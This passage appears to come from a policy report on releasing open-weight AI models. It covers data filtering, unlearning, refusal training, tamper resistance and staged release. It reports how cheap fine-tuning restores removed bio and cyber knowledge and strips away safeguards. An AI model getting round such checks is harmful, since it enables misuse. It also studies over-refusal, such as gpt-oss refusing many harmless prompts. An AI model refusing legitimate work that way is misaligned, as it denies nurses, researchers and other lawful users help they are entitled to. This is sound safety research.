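Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, propose lighter scrutiny for open models that are much less capable than the best closed models. This would spare most developers some work, but an open model that meets this test in 2027 may be more capable than the best models of 2025. Their framework partly guards against this with fixed limits that no release may cross and periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

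### When nobody knows the probability

No one can say whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. In the invented example, the benefit could therefore be anywhere from $100 million down to $100,000 a year, a range too wide to show whether spending $5 million is worthwhile.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a way to narrow the range. Analysts first describe how an attack would unfold. They then estimate a baseline for each part, as if attackers had no language models, using past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. Finally, they estimate how much a model would change each figure. This should work best for cyberattacks, which are common enough to leave a record. It works less well for engineered pandemics, which have few cases to count, and the paper acknowledges that a loss of human control has no such baseline.

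The break-even figure is useful even without a good estimate of the chance. People who oppose the mitigation in the example must either believe the chance is below 1 in 2,000 or dispute one of the other numbers, and either claim is easier to argue about than a general feeling that openness is safe.

A developer can compare two mitigations for the same model and the same threat without knowing p, because p, H and s are identical for both and cancel out. Suppose one mitigation removes half of the added risk for $5 million a year, and another removes a tenth of it for $500,000. Each tenth of the risk costs $1 million a year to remove with the first and $500,000 with the second. The second therefore removes more risk per dollar however likely a catastrophe is, although it may not remove enough by itself. For ranking mitigations, measuring d and c is more urgent than agreeing on p.

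### Harms too large to average

Very different dangers can have the same expected cost. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $100 billion and a one-in-a-million annual chance of losing $100 trillion both have an expected cost of $100 million a year. A rich country could recover from the first loss, but the second is close to a year of world economic output and might leave no survivors. It is therefore reasonable to pay more than the expected cost to avoid the second.

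But the test can also justify almost any restriction when the harm is very large. If H includes human extinction and the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards, even a tiny p can outweigh any cost to users, and no open model would pass the test.

A ceiling avoids both problems. A government would first set the highest yearly chance of the worst outcomes that it will accept, and forbid any release that exceeds it, whatever the benefits. It would then apply the cost-benefit test to releases below the ceiling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most mature safety-critical industries already judge their systems against acceptability criteria set in advance. AI companies have made little progress on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could check. Someone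 still has to choose the ceiling, and applying it requires some estimate of p.

### The value of waiting

The test treats publishing now and not publishing as equally final, but Tse and colleagues stress that only publishing is irreversible. The test therefore leaves out the benefit of keeping the choice open, which economists call option value.

In another invented example, a model would be worth $5 million a year to its users. Its developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, with an expected harm of $20 million a year, and a 90% chance that it is fairly safe, with an expected harm of $200,000 a year. Weighted by those probabilities, the expected harm is $2.18 million a year, so publishing immediately has an expected net gain of $2.82 million in the first year.

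Suppose three more months of testing would reveal whether the model is safe. The developer would then publish it only if it is, and in that case users would have it for nine months of the first year. Nine months of a safe model are worth $3.6 million after subtracting the expected harm. With a 90% chance that the model is safe, waiting is worth $3.24 million. This is more than immediate release is worth, even though immediate release is better than never publishing.

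The advantage depends on whether the tests can tell the two kinds of model apart. If they could not, the three months would be wasted in this example, and Krueger's warning suggests that a clean result will often leave the developer nearly as unsure as before. Waiting also gains little if a competitor publishes an equal model in the meantime. Lawful users cannot recover the time they lose, and Kapoor and colleagues say their method leaves out this loss.

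Delaying a release can reduce harm even if the developer learns nothing more about the model. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare. If they use a closed model to find and fix flaws before an open one reaches the same level, attackers who download the open model will find fewer flaws to exploit. This works only if the defenders have access to the closed model and install the fixes before the open model's weights are public.

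## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model through data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get past the refusals. If the knowledge is really missing, the attacker has to find it elsewhere and put it back.

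### How a filter works

Few AI companies explain how they filter their training data, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published their method and models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on data that included text related to biological weapons and others on data without it.

The researchers first had to decide what counted as dangerous, and chose 24,453 scientific papers from WMDP, a benchmark that tests weapons-related knowledge. The papers are fairly harmless, but they cover subjects such as how viruses become more infectious, so they can stand in for more dangerous texts.

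Next they classified the training documents. A language model extracted key terms from the papers, and a simple text search looked for those terms in every document. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to need further review. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then review the rest to distinguish technical papers from harmless text with the same vocabulary.

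The strict filter skipped this check and deleted every document the search flagged, about 8% of the main training data. A milder filter added the check in the last stage of training, where it deleted 5% of documents instead of 9%. It replaced them with flagged documents that passed the check, to keep roughly the same amount of science in the data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even with the check applied to all the data.

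O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens and tested each one on dangerous and ordinary subjects. Anyone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder test, in which the model rates each answer separately.

### What filtering achieved

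| Model | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, harder test | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on either test of dangerous biology. Filtering therefore removed nearly all the knowledge measured by the harder test, but only 40% to 50% of the knowledge measured by the multiple-choice test. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects from law to physics, hardly changed.

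O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on the dangerous papers. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards that developers add after training.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs only about $50 in rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be harder to get, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous papers would be harder to assemble than harmless stand-ins. If they are right, filtering mainly stops attackers who lack expert material.

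Filtering also failed to stop the models from using dangerous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. They argue that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long procedure that a beginner would need help to understand.

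### Other tests of filtering

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a one-third reduction in accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. They found no significant loss on ordinary tests, but did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

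Chen and colleagues also tried six ways to identify dangerous documents. The classifier that did best on artificial examples needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it only to check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data, so a developer may discover that a filter has failed only after training a model on the filtered data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer might then have to restart training.

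*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a token filter, which can hide one dangerous paragraph in a long article, whereas a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

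Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filter worked better as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models, and they cite another 2026 study that found it in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But all of these models are small, and the trend may not hold at the size of leading open models.

The evidence from gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters, is less encouraging. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the model's training data. But according to Casper and colleagues, the worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues described earlier found this filter ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune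 that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their data.

Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues add that filters aimed at toxic language or niche scientific topics have not given lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents that a filter can remove, but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without any precise knowledge. Filtering out a whole field protects better, but it also removes more of the knowledge that people working lawfully in that field could use.

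### Unlearning and why the knowledge returns

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer does not have to train a new one. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which was among the most durable unlearning methods in earlier tests. In circuit breaking, the developer collects texts the model should forget and texts it should retain. The developer then trains the model further to scramble its internal calculations on the texts to forget while preserving them on the others.

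Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test of dangerous biology. The differences appeared when people changed the model or gave it documents:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on dangerous papers | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails more than ten times sooner |
| Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text | Knowledge stays out | Knowledge quickly returns |
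| Question supplied with the answer in an abstract | Model uses the abstract | Model largely fails to use it |
| General benchmarks | Little change | Little change |

The knowledge returns because, as O'Brien and colleagues explain, training meant to remove it afterwards tends to leave it largely intact. The model only loses access to it, and a little more training restores that access. Rathi and Radford likewise found filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

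The Wikipedia result matters to deployers because a hospital that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own notes could restore dangerous knowledge without noticing. A vaccine laboratory that needs the removed knowledge can give a filtered model the relevant papers, but circuit breaking may stop a model from using them.

Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with either safeguard alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

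*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a newer approach, in which training gathers unwanted knowledge in one part of the weights so that the developer can delete it before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer could then offer the complete version to trusted users, such as experts. So far, the evidence comes from models with 64 million and 254 million parameters, and the removed subjects were Spanish and biology from Wikipedia.

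### What experts lose

O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, but a virologist needs the model for work closely related to the dangerous knowledge. They tested ordinary biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the test of dangerous knowledge.

The test of dangerous knowledge is therefore also the best evidence of what virologists lose when a model is filtered. One of its categories covers viral vectors, which are modified viruses that vaccine and gene-therapy developers use to carry genes into cells. When a filtered model answers fewer of these questions correctly, the researchers count the drop as extra safety, although a vaccine developer would find the model less useful.

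The filter also removed papers that were not especially dangerous. Random samples of the deleted documents included a review of infections and Crohn's disease, a blood study of hepatitis B patients and research on lung-transplant rejection. Even the milder filter deleted a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament. O'Brien and colleagues think the filter made many such mistakes, but did not measure how many. The deleted medical papers might have helped the model answer a doctor's questions.

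Two of the other experiments tested neighbouring fields. When Chen and colleagues set their filter too strictly, performance fell most in chemistry and biology, but the setting they chose caused no significant loss. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge and tested biology. At any given loss of medical ability, the token filter did less damage to biology than the document filter, and their largest models showed no noticeable loss on biology exam questions. These results suggest that a careful filter can largely avoid damaging neighbouring fields.

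Filtering is more likely to harm people who work in the removed field. After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's models scored ten times lower for correctness on common health questions. A filter aimed at chemical weapons could similarly make a model less useful to a toxicologist who studies nerve agents to treat poisoning. Chen and colleagues' general chemistry questions would not reveal that loss, and none of the three experiments tested toxicology or vaccine design directly.

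Supplying the model with documents can reduce the loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies hosting models could give trusted users a database of the missing knowledge, and that a laboratory running an open-weight model could build its own. This would help a vaccine team that already has the relevant papers more than a student who does not yet know which papers to look for.

### Protein models trained without viruses

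Biological models show more directly what experts lose. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Researchers use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of two open biological models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left many viral sequences out of the training data because someone might use the models to design dangerous viruses.

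Maiwald and colleagues tested this precaution by training versions of another protein model, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins. The largest had 3 billion parameters. They compared its predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. Removing viral proteins from training lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it about the same for others.

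The loss varied widely between virus families, with the correlation falling by 0.342 for retroviruses, which include HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filter would have made the model much less useful to an HIV researcher while removing almost no knowledge of influenza, which has caused several pandemics. One likely reason is that the unfiltered model performed best on retroviruses, so its correlation had less room to fall for other families.

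The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which are public. This almost entirely restored their performance on viruses, for less than $80 even for the largest model, and only slightly worsened their performance on other proteins.

An attacker and an HIV laboratory would pay the same $80 to restore the removed knowledge. That low price reduces both d, the share of the added risk that the filter removes, and c, the cost to each lawful user, in the earlier inequality. The filter may still stop people who lack the skill to retrain a model, at least until someone publishes a restored copy. A laboratory that works with protein models probably has that skill, so lawful experts are better off here than the pharmacist whose requests are repeatedly refused.

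Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. When they removed only some viral families, the model's performance on the others changed little, so narrow limits on data could leave most virologists unaffected. All of these tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins. They don't directly measure how much it would help someone build a weapon.

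### Chinese models with less offensive cyber ability

Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can weaken one side without weakening the other. In late 2026, several Chinese companies began trying such filtering on commercial models.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered out training material on developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). In a longer version of the article, Sunil and Baptista add that Tencent still trained the model on how to find and fix flaws.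 Tencent said its own specialists had found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. It planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson for Bloomberg, reported that Alibaba and Moonshot AI had also reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities, but it did not describe Alibaba's method. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, so users cannot retrain it to recover what the company removed.

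Ding and Anderson say the recent models from all three companies are better at defence, but they cite no test results. Even if Hy4 defends better than Tencent's previous model, it might have been better still with the data that was filtered out. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model would show whether filtering made it worse at defence, and neither news agency reports one.

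Some loss is likely. Tse and colleagues note that defenders use open-weight models to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. A security team may need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious before taking a hospital's computers offline to fix it, and analysts reverse-engineer malware to find out what it does. Both tasks depend on subjects that Tencent removed.

The benefit is also uncertain. Many attacks start with finding a flaw, which Hy4 can still do. And once the weights are public, an attacker may be able to restore much of the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on published guides to penetration testing.

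Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not a perfect one. Tencent could test that claim by comparing how well filtered and unfiltered versions of Hy4 repair software and analyse malicious code. It could then retrain the filtered version on public hacking guides and repeat its attack tests.

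## Refusals and tamper-resistant training in released weights

Even a carefully filtered model contains information that could help someone do harm, so developers also train it to refuse some requests. The effects of this training, including the mistakes it introduces, stay in a released model until someone removes them.

### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is to collect harmful questions, pair each one with a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 pairs and went through them five times. One version of the data had a short, fixed line of reasoning before each refusal, and training on it took ten minutes on eight chips. In the other version, the model reasoned at length before answering.

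Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used another language model as the grader. It rewarded responses that recognised a harmful request, offered safe advice instead, and kept dangerous details out of both the reasoning and the final answer. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so the reasoning needs checking because it can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal.

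In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that ten examples were enough to get a small reasoning model to start refusing. They suggest that the training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

Training on a set of harmful questions doesn't teach a model which similar questions are harmless. A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing may also refuse a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a tool that deletes parts of a refused request until it finds the shortest fragment that still causes a refusal. Here the fragment is "kill", and the model answers when it is replaced with "terminate". In another example from the paper, a model refuses to help write a misleading email for a security-awareness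 exercise.

Some deliberate refusals protect hardly anyone. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question is a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones. Researchers measure it with lists of harmless prompts that sound alarming. XSTest, an early list published by Röttger and colleagues in 2024, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to Zhou and colleagues. The unsafe prompts are needed to identify models that avoid over-refusal only by answering everything.

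OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, is much larger, with 80,000 prompts. A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them so that they only looked harmful, and a panel of models removed the failed rewrites. Across 25 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on the hard subset of OR-Bench, which consists of prompts that several strong models had refused. They also wrote new harmless prompts around the phrases that had triggered refusals in each model.

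| Model | Weights | Refused, OR-Bench hard subset | Refused, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 69.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Open | 29.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 29.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 52.4% | 56.7% |

The high rate for gpt-oss-20b fits the pattern in OR-Bench's earlier results. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study, tested 32 models and ranked both gpt-oss models among the three safest.

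The OR-Bench figures overstate the problem, however, because many of the supposedly harmless prompts are harmful. One asks how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. Zhou and colleagues asked three experts to judge 300 OR-Bench prompts, half from the hard subset and half from a set labelled toxic. The error rates they report imply that the experts considered about 56 of the 150 hard-subset prompts harmful. If that sample is typical, a model with perfect judgement would refuse about 37% of the subset. All of DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals could then have been correct, but gpt-oss-20b must have refused at least half of the prompts that really were harmless.

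The new prompts are better evidence that the models over-refuse, since the check that Zhou and colleagues applied to them missed only about one harmful prompt in 200. But they designed those prompts to provoke each model, so the rates don't show how often the models refuse ordinary requests.

Results also depend on how researchers count refusals. Some search the answers for phrases such as "I cannot", while others use a classifier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that, in fine-tuned models, a classifier built to detect unsafe text usually reported less over-refusal than a phrase search, because an unnecessary refusal contains nothing unsafe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals and uses a hand-filtered version of OR-Bench.

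Comparing rates from different papers is therefore risky. *STAR-S* (2026) reports 10.4% over-refusal on XSTest for a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, while Sun and colleagues report 3% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The gap may reflect a difference between the models or between the tests.

### What a 1% error rate means

Malicious requests are rare, so even a low error rate can mean that nearly all refusals are mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. It stops 9 of these and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. That is about 10,000 legitimate requests, which make up more than 99.9% of all refusals.

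Suppose each wrongful refusal wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, because she only has to reword the question. Stopping one malicious request then costs about $1,100 in users' time. If that request was for a scam message that would have taken $200 from someone, the refusals cost more than they save.

But if answering a request about a biological weapon has a 1-in-10-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe costing $100 billion, stopping the request prevents an expected $10,000 of harm, nine times the cost of the refusals. The refusals break even at a chance of about 1 in 90 million. A developer could therefore accept many wrongful refusals about pathogens, very few about fraud, and almost none about swearing.

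A dollar is a reasonable estimate of the cost if rewording the prompt works. When Zhou and colleagues replaced only the phrase that had caused the refusal, the models answered 72% to 100% of the XSTest prompts they had refused, but only 40% to 62% of those from OR-Bench. Software had found the phrase for them, whereas a user has to guess. The cost would be far higher for a nurse who needs to look up a dose quickly. Nurses and security analysts are also likely to meet more refusals than the average user.

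The example also assumes that all nine people the model stops then give up. If only one does and the other eight download an altered copy, there are 10,000 failed requests for each misuse prevented, instead of 1,100.

### The safety tax

Refusal training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Huang and colleagues measured it in three reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each. They tested each model on GPQA, the science test mentioned earlier, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

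| Model | Refusal training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 | Short reasoning | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 | Long reasoning | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Short reasoning | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Long reasoning | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO | Short reasoning | 34.9% | 1.2% |
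| LIMO | Long reasoning | 41.4% | 30.5% |

The refusals with short reasoning made all three models much safer but much less accurate at reasoning. They cut s1.1's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 91.6% to 48.8%. Its average over three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the underlying model's 40.8% before reasoning training. The refusals with long reasoning usually reduced accuracy less, but they also improved safety less. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

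Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their simple safety training contained harmful questions and no ordinary mathematics, and a model trained on the same few words of reasoning before every answer may learn to reason less about everything.

Later work supports that suspicion. Xie and colleagues, including Tiansheng Huang, who also led *Safety Tax*, reproduced the loss in a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Training on the short refusals reduced its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model rewrite the training examples in its own words and trained it on those instead, the reasoning score fell only to 48.7%. The average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% after training on the original examples. So much of the damage came from training the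 model to imitate an unfamiliar style.

Another way to reduce the loss is to change less of the model. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA makes a reasoning model about as safe as full retraining does and keeps its reasoning close to the original model's. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also recommends LoRA for preserving performance, but did not test it on reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), however, says that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

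Sun and colleagues go further and claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. They train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculate the change to the weights that would most improve safety, *s*, and the change that would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, which means that their dot product *s·r* is negative, they replace *s* with

**s − (s·r / |r|²) r**

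This removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. The rest is at right angles to *r*, so a small enough step does not harm reasoning. Real training steps have a finite size, so some harm can still build up.

Sun and colleagues found little loss of capability in their own tests. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The average rose slightly for a smaller model and a larger one. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU. It is still too strong to call the safety tax "eliminated", because the 7-billion-parameter model dropped six points on one of the coding tests. But the losses are far smaller than those of 2025, which suggests that a careful developer can avoid most of the safety tax.

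Over-refusal has proved harder to avoid. Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training for that model:

| Safety training | Over-refusal, average of three tests | Safety, average of two tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

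The harmless examples look dangerous, and training rewards the model for explaining why they are safe and then answering them. Adding these examples cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered the safety score by only three points. But the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as it had before safety training. A developer that tested only mathematics and coding would conclude that safety training had left the model almost as useful as before.

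### Training that resists removal

People can quickly remove the safeguards on current open models, as the Financial Times reported in May 2026. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make this harder. While training the model to refuse, the developer simulates an attacker retraining it, then adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive and the model keeps its other abilities. Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal too much trouble for most people who would try it.

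TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known method of this kind. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside other defences. The study subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering and scored, from 0 to 1, how much harmful help each model then gave. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker.

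Every model scored above 0.74 after the worst attack. The undefended version of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, scored 0.88, and the version with TAR scored 0.12 lower. In achieving this, TAR had cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% even before any attack. Eight percentage points of that drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The defences CTRL and T-Vaccine left two Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, about what guessing would achieve, since most of the questions have ten options. Both models still gave harmful help after tampering.

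The results were better against a weaker attack, where a defence called Booster, once tuned by Hossain and colleagues, reduced one model's post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07. All the tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack. Tamper resistance may therefore delay only weak attempts. Most of the models tested were small, but two larger ones were just as easy to alter.

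Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a tamper-resistance defence often report that it survives training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only a few hundred training steps. One reason is that developers usually train a defence against a narrow range of attacks, and a different attack can get around it. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

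Few companies report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published tests of adversarial retraining before release. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that score well.

Tamper resistance could also hinder lawful modifiers, because they retrain models too. An ideal defence would block retraining on weapons but allow retraining on medical notes, but both change the same weights. Hossain and colleagues used MMLU-Pro to measure what a model had lost, so their results don't show how well a defended model would learn a hospital's notes. A model that has lost more than half its score before the hospital retrains it is a poor choice anyway.

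A defence can also help a modifier who wants to keep a model's refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama with a defence called CRL averaged 0.26 for harmful help, compared with 0.35 without it, and CRL left its MMLU-Pro score about the same. CRL made almost no difference against malicious attacks, so for now this kind of defence is more useful for preventing accidental loss of refusals than for stopping attackers.

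Casper and colleagues also discuss training false beliefs about dangerous procedures into the model. This could be worse for lawful users than a refusal. A toxicologist who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a confident wrong answer may act on it. The false beliefs can also affect what the model says about related subjects.

Research may improve these methods, and some people want governments to pay for it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should develop guardrails that are hard to remove, and should share those guardrails with China. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested would yet justify such a payment.

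### Whom the refusals still stop

One view is that refusals in released weights burden only honest users, like the pharmacist in the earlier example. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable safeguards, so attackers have plenty of alternatives. The pharmacist could download one of those copies too, but her employer probably wouldn't allow it, and she would lose the useful refusals along with the mistaken ones.

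The opposing view is that refusals in the weights protect the many people who use open models through a bank's chatbot or a cloud company's API, where only the bank or the cloud company can retrain the model. These refusals come with the model, so they offer protection even when the deployer has added no filter. They also help to prevent accidents. Someone who asks for help with a dangerous home repair, or asks about medicines during a crisis, isn't trying to defeat a safeguard and may stop when the model declines.

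This protection varies by language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four small, unaltered open models on harmful requests. The models refused 83% to 100% of the requests in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali, so a Somali speaker could often have got an answer without trying to get around the refusals.

For systemic risk, the first view is largely right. A biological attack takes persistence, and a persistent person can get past a refusal, as the worst-case study of gpt-oss showed. A developer deciding whether weights are safe to publish should therefore treat the model's refusals as almost no protection. This also undermines the strongest argument for over-refusal in the invented example, because the $10,000 benefit of stopping a request about a biological weapon depended on the attacker giving up.

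The second view is more convincing for everyday misuse and accidents, where people are less determined. But preventing one of these incidents usually saves much less than preventing part of a catastrophe, so refusals are only worthwhile if fewer of them are wrongful. If each of the nine stopped requests would have cost someone $200 and each wrongful refusal costs $1, the savings cover about 1,800 wrongful refusals per million requests. That is an error rate of 0.18%, instead of the 1% in the example. Training on harmless look-alikes, as Sun and colleagues did, is a more promising way to reach that rate than making the refusals harder to remove.

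## Staged, gated and withheld releases

Safeguards inside the weights give little protection against a determined attacker, so a developer has the most control over a model before anyone else has a copy. It can decide who receives the weights, when, and what everyone else may use in the meantime. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient from models nobody outside the company can use to models anyone can download.

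### Five ways to release a model

| Option | What people get | Risk it controls | What lawful users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | The weights, for anyone | None beyond what the weights themselves resist | Nothing |
| Vetted download | The weights, for approved organisations | Misuse by people who would fail the checks, until a copy leaks | Individuals and small firms may lose the download; approved users lose time and the right to share copies |
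| Research access | Close study of the model on the developer's machines, for approved researchers | Most leaks, and misuse by the general public | Businesses lose all use of the model; researchers need the developer's permission |
| Hosted access | Answers through a website or API | Unsupervised retraining, and any misuse that filters and monitors catch | Local use, free modification and a version that nobody can withdraw |
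| No release | Nothing | Misuse by outsiders, apart from theft | Everything the model could have done for them |

A staged release starts low in this table and moves up as testing proceeds.

For a vetted download, the developer sends the files only to applicants it approves. Hugging Face has a feature for this. On a demonstration page there, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, applicants log in and read the conditions, and someone reviews each request by hand before granting access. But any approved user can pass the files on. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network.

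Research access and hosted access avoid this kind of leak because the weights stay on the developer's machines. Research access might also let a researcher do things an ordinary API doesn't allow, such as examining the model's internal calculations or retraining it under supervision. But a developer can turn away a researcher whose findings might embarrass it.

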